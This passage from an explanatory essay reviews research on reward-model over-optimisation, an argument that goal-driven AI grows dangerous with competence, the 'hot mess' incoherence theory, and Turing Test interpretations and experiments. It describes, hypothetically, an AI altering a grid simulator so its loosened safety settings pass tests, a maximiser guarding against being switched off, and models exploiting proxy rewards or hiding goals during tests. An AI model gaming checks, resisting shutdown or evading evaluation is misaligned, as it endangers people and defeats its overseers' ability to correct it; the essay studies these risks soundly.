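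Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The stronger model did not exploit the proxy sooner, which is mildly reassuring, but two sizes, both small by current standards, are weak evidence about far more capable systems.

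Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold scores. These methods still optimise a proxy, because the comparisons are a limited sample of what people want.

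These results support part of the sceptic's guess, because too much optimisation made the systems less useful. Moderate optimisation steadily improved them, though, so a developer who tested only that much might have concluded that more was better. After their usefulness peaked, the systems still kept getting better at raising the proxy score. Nobody was harmed, but the systems were only writing answers to be scored.

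### A penalty for drifting

In RLHF, developers usually regularise by penalising the model for drifting from where it started. Training then maximises

expected proxy reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the price of drifting. The reward model learned from answers like the original model's, so it should be most reliable near that starting point. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like early stopping. It kept the model from drifting as far, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

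Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a certain worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 100,000. If training raises that to one time in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 100 even though the model's other answers are no better than before, and the KL is only about 0.006, far less than in the two-answer example.

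They then looked for such errors in two reward models that were available in 2024. The scores of random and ordinary text mostly looked light-tailed, meaning that extreme scores were very rare. A search for text with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting. Giving the highest-scoring answer in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

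Light-tailed errors are not enough to make optimisation safe. If the errors had been both light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score should not, in theory, have fallen, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were linked to quality. Answer length could be one such link. If longer answers are usually better in the training examples, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps, and optimisation will then produce answers that are bad because they are long.

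How much drift is safe should also depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this from a simplified model of the problem. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL allowed. Once K exceeds log M, more drift brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Data helps slowly. To double the gain, log M has to be four times as large, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

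Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which of the two is better for that proxy, but the formula with the square root fit the larger proxies better. Like the 2022 experiments, these used a model's preferences in place of people's.

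### Useful before it is dangerous

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that when a program pursues a fixed goal that judges only outcomes, the danger comes from its competence. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an equally arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something people couldn't live in. The sceptic, by contrast, expected such a program to prove useless before it became dangerous, which would have given people a warning.

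Their more realistic example is a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded when there are few outages and the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the program loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages become less frequent, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. The program would need some competence to get its changes to the software accepted.

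Engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them. Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to forbid in advance, and they prove a lower limit on how much information a safe goal has to contain:

Bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D depends on how far the required level of safety lies above what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. If the required level is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal gives about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal must then contain at least D/p, or 4 million, bits of information about what people want. D is divided by p because any safe outcome the designer describes may turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to cover many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues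 suggest that, for a real coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes might be necessary.

The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is far from how people's values work. The single sentence "the hospital must keep its power" rules out a vast number of bad outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the number of bits would still be huge, but this argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. A broad group such as "the hospital keeps its power" will usually contain something that the agent can achieve, even if any particular way of achieving it is unlikely, and then p is much larger and the limit much lower. So the theorem shows how bad things could be if values were hard to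 generalise, but not that values are in fact hard to generalise.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with very little information about people's wishes can do better than an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it only gently. This supports the sceptic's view that restraint makes an optimiser more useful. But it also suggests that the sceptic had the order wrong, and that as optimisation increases, a system may become useful, then less useful, and then dangerous. Its owner may have come to depend on it by the time it starts getting worse.

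### Does uncertainty favour holding back?

Barak's side of the exchange also saw uncertainty as a reason to hold back. The reply is that a maximiser with sound probabilities already allows for uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that a program is choosing between two plans whose true values, as before, come from a standard normal distribution. It has measured the familiar plan's value well and the unfamiliar plan's value badly.

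| Plan | Score | Variance of the error | Share of the score to believe | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 0.25 | 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 4 | 1 / 5 = 0.2 | 0.6 |

A program that maximised the score would choose the unfamiliar plan, but an expected-utility maximiser chooses the familiar one without needing a separate rule about caution. Aouad and colleagues use the same idea in a proof. If the proxy for each answer is its average true reward given all the data, then any policy's average true reward equals its average proxy reward. A program can't over-optimise such a proxy, because raising one average raises the other.

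The reply depends on the model being right. If the model assigns both errors a variance of 0.25, the program keeps 80% of the unfamiliar plan's score, so it predicts 2.4 but gets 0.6 on average. Subtracting a point from the estimate for every unfamiliar plan would have prevented this, since 2.4 − 1 is less than the familiar plan's 1.6. Regularisation therefore helps protect against errors in the program's model, provided the designer can tell which plans are unfamiliar.

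The reply also depends on the goal. Barak pointed out that people have learned to diversify their investments, but a program with a correct model won't always do that. Suppose a program can bet any number of its paperclips at even odds on a coin that it knows will land in its favour 60% of the time. If its utility is the number of paperclips it has, it bets everything in every round, because that gives the highest expected number. After ten rounds, the expected number is about six times what it started with, but there is a 99.4% chance that it has none left. A person could have the same beliefs about the coin but bet only part of their stock, because they care less about each additional paperclip.

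Even a prudent maximiser takes precautions only for its own purposes. A paperclip maximiser planning for an uncertain future might store spare wire and guard against people who could switch it off. Uncertainty gives it no reason to protect anything its utility function leaves out.

### Are more intelligent systems less coherent?

Barak had another reason to doubt that a highly intelligent AI would pursue a single goal to the extreme. He was sympathetic to the "hot mess theory" of Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, which proposes that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). Sohl-Dickstein argued that acting only to maximise a utility function is itself an extremely strong constraint on behaviour, and that this constraint should be harder for a more complex system to satisfy.

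He tested the idea with a survey. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Anthropic, the AI company that Sohl-Dickstein later joined, describes the survey as measuring subjective judgements by experts.

In the 2023 thread, one commenter noted that the people surveyed disagreed a great deal about coherence, so it is unclear what they were ranking. An agent can have many goals without being incoherent. A program that values paperclips at 1, thumbtacks at 2 and staples at 3 has several goals, but it can add up the values and maximise the total. By the commenter's definition, an agent is incoherent when it works against itself, for example by spending money to make paperclips and then more money to melt them down. People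 may seem incoherent only because their goals are complicated. Another commenter expected advanced AIs to have many desires, as people do, and thought this would make little difference to the danger unless some of those desires closely matched our own.

Incoherent agents can also do harm. A contributor to the forum discussion *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* takes the argument to claim that only more coherent agents can harm weaker ones, and rejects it. Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion was weaker, that superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal is unlikely, but the objection is still relevant. People are often inconsistent, yet they have driven many other species to extinction. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. A commenter defending Barak's essay in the thread conceded that a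 superintelligent hot mess could still threaten humanity, most likely if people were a real threat to it.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with experiments. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 0. A model that alternates between 8 and 12 has a bias of 0, because its answers average 10, and a variance of 4. Both have the same total error, but the first is consistently wrong and the second is erratic. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. They adapted this measure to multiple-choice questions and to programming tasks, where they recorded which tests the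 model's code passed.

Hägele and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Incoherence rose the longer a model reasoned or acted. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose noisily with size. Averaging over several attempts reduced incoherence, which suggests that engineers could remove some of it. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

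A forum critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the measure can't support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The objection seems right, because the measure shows whether a model's mistakes repeat, and a model could make erratic arithmetic mistakes while reliably working towards a goal over many steps. The measure also compares the model's answers with the ones the experimenters wanted, so it can't detect a model that coherently pursues a different goal but gives the right answers during the test.

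The experiments give some reason to think that current methods won't produce a pure maximiser by accident. But the sceptic's claim was about what such a program would be like if somebody built one, and the incoherence of other systems doesn't settle that.

### Do the remedies carry over?

Barak doubted that over-optimisation would be an insurmountable obstacle, because engineers already understand it. A LessWrong commenter replied that nobody has well-understood remedies for machines with human-level or greater abilities. The commenter added that the proposed remedies tend to make systems less competitive, so developers might not use them even if they worked. The commenter agreed that the obstacle was not insurmountable, and said that even Yudkowsky accepts this but predicts that people won't overcome it in time.

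The commenter's doubt is reasonable, because early stopping works only if somebody can tell when to stop. The workshop's owner had five records to test against, and Gao and colleagues had a gold model. For a plan that nobody can evaluate, such as a new design for a whole economy, there may be no check until it is too late. A capable system might also interfere with the check, as the program did when it altered the grid's simulator. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

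Regularisation also limits the benefits, because a model kept close to its starting point can't do much that its makers couldn't already get from it. People want very capable AI partly because it might find cures or designs that nobody has thought of. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the goal while the system works, by letting people correct it as they watch and letting it ask when it is unsure. Gao and colleagues estimated that in a simple version, where developers divide the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one, the final gold score should rise in proportion to log k. Going from one round to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred. The estimate assumes that feedback stays as informative in the last round as in the first, which is doubtful once the system's answers become too difficult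 for people to judge.

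## How did Turing replace the question whether machines can think?

In his 1950 paper, Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test. The critic in the 2023 exchange, who wanted people to ask what a machine does and how, credited Turing with a test that let them leave "sterile debates" about intelligence behind. But Turing spent nearly half of the paper answering people who believed that machines could not think, and scholars still disagree about what he meant the test to show.

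### Why he did not define "think"

Turing wrote that the question ought to begin with definitions of "machine" and "think". One could base them on how people normally use the words, but he called this "dangerous" because it suggested that a Gallup poll could answer the question. He thought that was absurd, so he replaced the question with a closely related one in much less ambiguous words.

This argument is rather hasty. A poll could show that people call a mushroom poisonous if eating it makes them ill, but somebody would still have to find out which mushrooms do that. Likewise, after a poll about the word "think", we would still have to find out what machines can do. Turing's worry makes more sense when people already agree about what a machine does and still disagree about whether to call it thinking.

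Turing also found "machine" hard to define. He wanted to allow any engineering technique, including one whose inventors could not explain why it worked, but to exclude people born in the usual way. These conditions were still too broad, because a biologist might one day grow a person from a single skin cell, and nobody would call that building a thinking machine. He therefore allowed only digital computers. He argued that this excluded less than it seemed to, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a limited number of definite states.

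### The imitation game

Turing first described a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man. The man and woman type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, he might say the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can say the same.

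Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place, and whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman. He wrote that these questions "replace our original."

Some commentators think the machine has to pass as a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because Turing later had a man play the other part, and in 1952 described the machine as pretending to be a man. James Moor, another philosopher, also defends the usual reading, that the machine has to pass as a human being.

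Typed conversation kept physical abilities out of the game. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But the interrogator could ask about almost anything else. In Turing's examples, a player asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge declines, saying he never could write poetry. The player takes 15 seconds to find a checkmate. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on this mistake, but later in the paper he explained that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

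A machine can therefore lose the game by being too good at something. Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because he would be too slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He raised the objection that machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but was very different from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if somebody could build a machine that played the game well anyway.

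### A forecast, not a pass mark

Turing asked whether any imaginable computer could do well at the game, not whether the computers of 1950 could. He also believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the computer after five minutes of questioning.

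Turing measured storage in binary digits, so his figure of 10^9 is about 125 megabytes, or roughly 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer. He expected programming to be the main difficulty. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that about sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. He suggested that it might be quicker to program something like a child's mind and then educate it.

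The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from Turing's forecast for the year 2000, which included the 70 per cent and the five minutes that people often treat as the rules for passing. It points out that the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. Turing could have been wrong about the year 2000 and still have proposed a good test. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes that he didn't set the length or number of games, and that there are several accounts of how to score them (Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*). The scoring method can change the result. Suppose that the man passes as the woman in 40 of 100 games, and a machine passes as the human in 35 of 100. The machine passes if the interrogator must be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, but fails if it must do at least as well as the man.

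| Scoring rule | Games out of 100 in which the machine must pass as the human | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It misleads interrogators as often as the man does | At least 40 | Fails |
| It meets the figure in the 1950 forecast | At least 30 | Passes |
| It does better than chance | More than 50 | Fails |

Turing's words best support the comparison with the man, since he made it when he introduced the new questions. His later forecast also counts against treating 70 per cent as the pass mark. In January 1952 he told BBC listeners that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a game with no questions barred, as Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. If fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes had been enough to pass, he would have doubled his estimate in two years. It seems more likely that he was forecasting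 two different achievements.

### The question he kept

Turing wrote that "we cannot altogether abandon" the original question, because people would disagree about whether the new one was a suitable replacement. Yet soon after, having given the forecast, he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

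Turing could consistently refuse to let common usage decide whether machines can think and still predict what that usage would become. He might have thought that "think" was too vague in 1950 to give the question a definite answer, and that experience with computers would change how people used the word. Predicting how people will talk also doesn't imply that they will be right.

Turing's replies to critics show why he could not abandon the old question. Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who later joined the radio discussion, said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same is true of another person. He added that we usually avoid this problem by following "the polite convention that everyone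 thinks".

Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to check whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined a machine that has written a sonnet comparing somebody to a summer's day. An examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that people take the phrase to mean a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as "an easy contrivance".

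Turing needed this argument for letting conversation count as evidence of thought. He hoped that people who made Jefferson's objection would accept the test once they saw what the objection implied. But he expected people to have no interest in any criterion if they believed that God gives souls only to humans, or if they simply dreaded thinking machines, so for them the new question could not replace the old one.

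### A definition or a criterion?

The psychologist Robert French credits Turing with an "elegant operational definition of thinking" (French (2000), in *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years*). An operational definition explains a word by a procedure, for example by defining temperature as whatever a thermometer reads. On this reading, a machine thinks if and only if it does well in the imitation game. The philosopher Ned Block and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges also read the test as a definition.

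Copeland quotes all three and disagrees with them. Turing called the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", and Copeland takes this to mean that success is sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He compares success in the game to breathing spontaneously, which shows that a person is alive, although a patient on a ventilator may be alive too. Copeland's main evidence is Turing's remark that machines might think in a way very different from ours. Such a machine might stand out in conversation and lose, so thinking can't simply mean success in the game.

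The distinction affects an objection that Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy raised in 1956. A machine that looked up its replies in a gigantic table would pass the test without thinking, so passing can't be what thinking is. Copeland accepts that this would refute a definition, because a definition has to hold in every imaginable world. For example, no imaginable world contains a married bachelor. But he argues that Turing claimed only that machines that pass in the actual world think, and no actual machine could store such a table and search it in a reasonable time.

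Copeland seems clearly right that Turing's test was not a definition of thinking. In the 1952 radio discussion, Turing said he did not want to define thinking. If he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He didn't see why the speakers needed to agree on a definition. According to Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, several listeners complained to the BBC that nobody had defined thinking.

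It is less certain that Turing thought passing was sufficient. In the same broadcast he described a version in which members of a jury question a hidden player, and said that one might call it a test of whether the machine thinks. But to avoid begging the question, he suggested calling the machines that passed "Grade A". He said that whether machines could pass was not the same question as whether they think, but was near enough for the speakers' purpose.

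### Evidence of thinking

Moor justifies the test on inductive grounds. Passing it is good evidence of intelligence, but later evidence can outweigh it. For example, we would change our minds if we learned that a hidden person had been typing the machine's replies.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some machine can think. You expect a thinking machine to win a long session half the time, and an unthinking one to win 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one win raises your estimate to

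(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

If a second session is independent of the first, another win raises the probability to about 92%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also favours a probabilistic reading, on which many long sessions with skilled players are much stronger evidence than one short session. It adds that Turing never explained how much confidence a given level of success should produce.

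Turing's comparison with an oral examination fits Moor's reading well. An examiner takes good answers as a sign that the student understands, but may reconsider after finding notes up the student's sleeve. But this reading doesn't remove the question whether machines can think, because to say that an unthinking machine would win 5% of the time, you need some idea of what an unthinking machine is. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, objects that on Moor's reading we learn from the test only that intelligence is some property that success indicates. She thinks Turing was also interested in what intelligence is.

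### The observer's response

Proudfoot bases her own reading on a report that Turing wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in 1948. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends "as much" on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are hardly tempted to imagine intelligence. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

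Turing then described an experiment that he said he had tried in a less ideal form. A poor chess player sits in one room. A second poor player sits in another room with somebody who works out a chess program's moves with pencil and paper. The first player plays against one of them and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Proudfoot regards this as the earliest version of the imitation game.

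She concludes that Turing treated intelligence somewhat as many philosophers treat colour. On their view, part of what it means for a tomato to be red is that it looks red to normal people in normal light. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, states the criterion for a computer x roughly as follows:

x thinks if, in the actual world, x appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

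If seeming intelligent under the right conditions is part of being intelligent, then asking whether a machine would seem intelligent is a way of asking whether it is. That would explain why Turing called the new question a "variant" of the old one, and why he hid the players and made the machine deceive somebody instead of setting it a list of tasks.

The philosopher Peter Millican instead reads the 1948 section as a warning against the prejudice of calling a machine unintelligent because we know how it works. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that Proudfoot's reading would encourage engineers to build machines that merely deceive. Proudfoot replies that a machine built only to deceive need not do better than others. The interrogator also knows that one player is a machine, and early contests showed that interrogators would rather mistake a person for a machine than a machine for a person. Her reading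 also doesn't make intelligence a matter of popular opinion, an idea Turing had ruled out with his remark about the Gallup poll.

Proudfoot's reading explains the design of the game well, but the 1948 passage supports it less than she suggests. Turing wrote about the extent to which we "regard" something as intelligent, so he may have been describing what affects our judgements rather than what makes them true. Proudfoot answers that the point would then be too ordinary to deserve such emphasis. But it was less ordinary in 1948, when many people were sure that no machine could be intelligent, and Turing may have wanted them to notice that knowing the rules affected their judgement.

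Whichever reading is right, the passage applies to the sceptic in the 2023 exchange. Anyone who describes a program as code that maximises a utility has given the rule behind its behaviour. Turing would expect that description to make the program seem less intelligent, even to someone who had just lost to it at chess.

### Was the test an escape from definitions?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett partly agrees with the critic. In a passage that Proudfoot quotes, he says Turing meant the test to be "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", though Dennett also considers it a real test of thinking. The 1952 broadcast supports the critic on one point, since Turing plainly wanted people to investigate machines without first agreeing on what "thinking" means.

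But Turing still cared whether machines could think. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, described the 1950 paper as "propaganda", meant to persuade philosophers and scientists that computers could behave in ways these readers would have to count as intelligent. If Gandy is right, Turing was taking a side in the debate, and the critic is wrong to suggest that he found it sterile.

The game also suits only half of the critic's programme, because an interrogator learns something about what a machine does but cannot see through a teleprinter how it does it. Two machines could give the same answers by different methods, and one of them might be a pure maximiser that converses well because it predicts that doing so will produce more paperclips.

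Turing still made some decisions about what intelligence involves. He told his radio audience that the important thing was to separate the properties of a brain that they wanted to discuss from those that they did not, such as its having the consistency of cold porridge. By choosing typed conversation, he excluded looks, voice and strength, and kept whatever shows in words. Müller and Cannon, who think that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, could ask whether five minutes of typing would reveal that ability. They would then be arguing about what intelligence is, even without a definition.

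## Does passing the Turing Test settle anything?

In 1950 no machine could play the imitation game well enough to make it worth running, but large language models can, and several research groups have tested them. The groups disagree about whether any model has passed, and those that report a pass don't conclude that the model thinks.

### A machine that people chose over a person

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) makes the clearest claim of success. Jones and Bergen, who first released their results in 2025, recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then had to say which was the person after at most five minutes. A typical conversation had about eight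 messages, none longer than 300 characters.

Jones and Bergen prompted every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful background such as recent news. In some games they also gave the model the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

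| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often, so they found it more convincing than the real people it played against. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that an interrogator can only compare each player with an idea of what people and machines are like. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was ruder than they expected an AI to be.

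The interrogators also asked few of the questions Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a player was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems, which may have depended more on intelligence in 1950 than it does now.

The researchers then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, with 205 new people from Prolific. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

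### Why another experiment found the opposite

In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, including Proudfoot, tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely. They ran their games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, set no time limit, kept the players in separate rooms, and excluded people with relevant expertise. They also ran the game between a man and a woman to compare the machine's success with the man's, as Turing had proposed.

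The interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo correctly in 36 of 37 games, but told the man from the woman in 16 of 37. The man therefore won 21 games and the machine won one, so the machine failed by Turing's comparison and by every other scoring rule in use.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits helped the machines in earlier experiments. Their own games against the computer averaged about 14 minutes. But their data give this explanation little support, because a game's length did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Only four of their 74 games ended within five minutes, and the interrogator was right in all four.

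Jones and Bergen's longer games don't settle the matter either. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa-3.1's success fell from 65% to 56% when the time tripled. Giving interrogators more time may have caused the drop, but a difference of that size could also be chance.

The model and its prompt probably matter more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and GPT-4o, which is from the same family as GPT-4-Turbo, won only 21% of its games without a persona. In Canterbury, the model had instructions to be a student, but also to use formal language, keep to two sentences and seldom ask questions in return. A student who chats like that might well arouse suspicion. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may apply to other language models, and that retesting may have to wait for several more generations. That seems too confident, because they tested one model with one prompt, and a newer model with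 a different prompt had done far better elsewhere.

GPT-4-Turbo fails by all the usual scoring rules and GPT-4.5 with its persona passes by all of them, so the choice of rule matters more for LLaMa-3.1, whose 56% is almost exactly the man's success rate in Canterbury. The Canterbury rate comes from only 37 games and from different interrogators, so we can't use it to decide such a close case. The lowest pass mark in use, 30%, comes from reading Turing's forecast as a rule. In 2014 the organisers of one contest used it to declare that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. ELIZA came close to that mark with participants from Prolific.

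### Clues that judges miss

Interrogators also differ in what they look for. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because its training data probably included much less Finnish than English. Each of the 36 participants acted as a judge and also answered another judge's questions. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. To reduce their own influence on the result, the researchers had the model write the prompt that told it how to behave.

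In the final judgements, 17 people were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many had treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only two of the 23 earlier judgements that cited it were correct. The model had usually written the more colloquial answer.

Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But this standard is lenient when there are so few judges. By the usual 95% margin, the result is compatible with Finnish judges in general being right about two-thirds of the time. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that judges might have used.

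Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, investigated whether judges fail because there are no clues or because they miss them. Their 3,824 participants judged written answers instead of conversations. Each read a short story, about a deception or a misunderstanding for example, and two answers to a question about it. One answer came from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5, and the participant had to say which was which.

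People distinguished both models' answers from human ones better than chance, but their score fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5, on a scale where 0 means guessing. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge. A simple statistical model, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. People gave too much weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones but no longer distinguished GPT-5's.

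This makes it less likely that a pass means the machine writes just as people do. But Zhao and colleagues did not ask the models to imitate anyone. A model told to be brief and make typing errors might hide many of these clues, so we can't assume the interrogators in San Diego had equally good clues.

Other versions of the test give judges different evidence. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time, so a machine that types convincingly may still be recognisable when it talks. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a machine use ten years of private messages to imitate one of the researchers to that person's friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real researcher over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. When the machine competed with friends who were also imitating the researcher, judges picked the machine in 7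 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the samples are too small to show whether the machine imitates the researcher well.

### Did the results end the argument?

Researchers who report that a machine has passed the test are cautious about what a pass means. Jones and Bergen say that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. Segersven and Henttonen describe the test as a way to find out whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. Temtsin and colleagues still consider success evidence of human-like intelligence, but they deny that any machine has passed under Turing's rules.

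On Moor's reading, that success is good but not conclusive evidence, the results help less than one might hope. In the earlier example, one win raised the probability that a machine could think from 10% to 53%, on the assumption that a thinking machine would win half the time and an unthinking one 5% of the time. But hardly anyone believes that ELIZA thinks, and it won 23% of its five-minute games. If that figure replaces the 5%, one win raises the probability to only

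(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.23) ≈ 19%

The calculation is even less help with GPT-4.5, which won 73% of its games. Someone who is sure that it doesn't think has to accept that an unthinking machine can win that often, and will then give a win little weight as evidence of thought. Others who believe that it does think will see the score as confirmation. Repeating the experiment won't resolve the disagreement, because both sides already accept the score. They would need some other way to decide what an unthinking machine can do.

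### The look-up table

Shannon and McCarthy objected that a machine could pass the Turing Test without thinking, by looking up its replies in a huge table. Block developed the objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. In his version, programmers write out every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side sounds sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would sound like a person for an hour, although it only searched a list.

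A rough count shows how long the list would be. In the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran, the interrogator typed about four messages to each player. Suppose each message has ten words, and ten different words would make sense at each point. The interrogator could then type 10^40 different sequences, and the machine would need a reply ready for each. In the 15-minute games the interrogator typed about 11 messages, which allows 10^110 sequences, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

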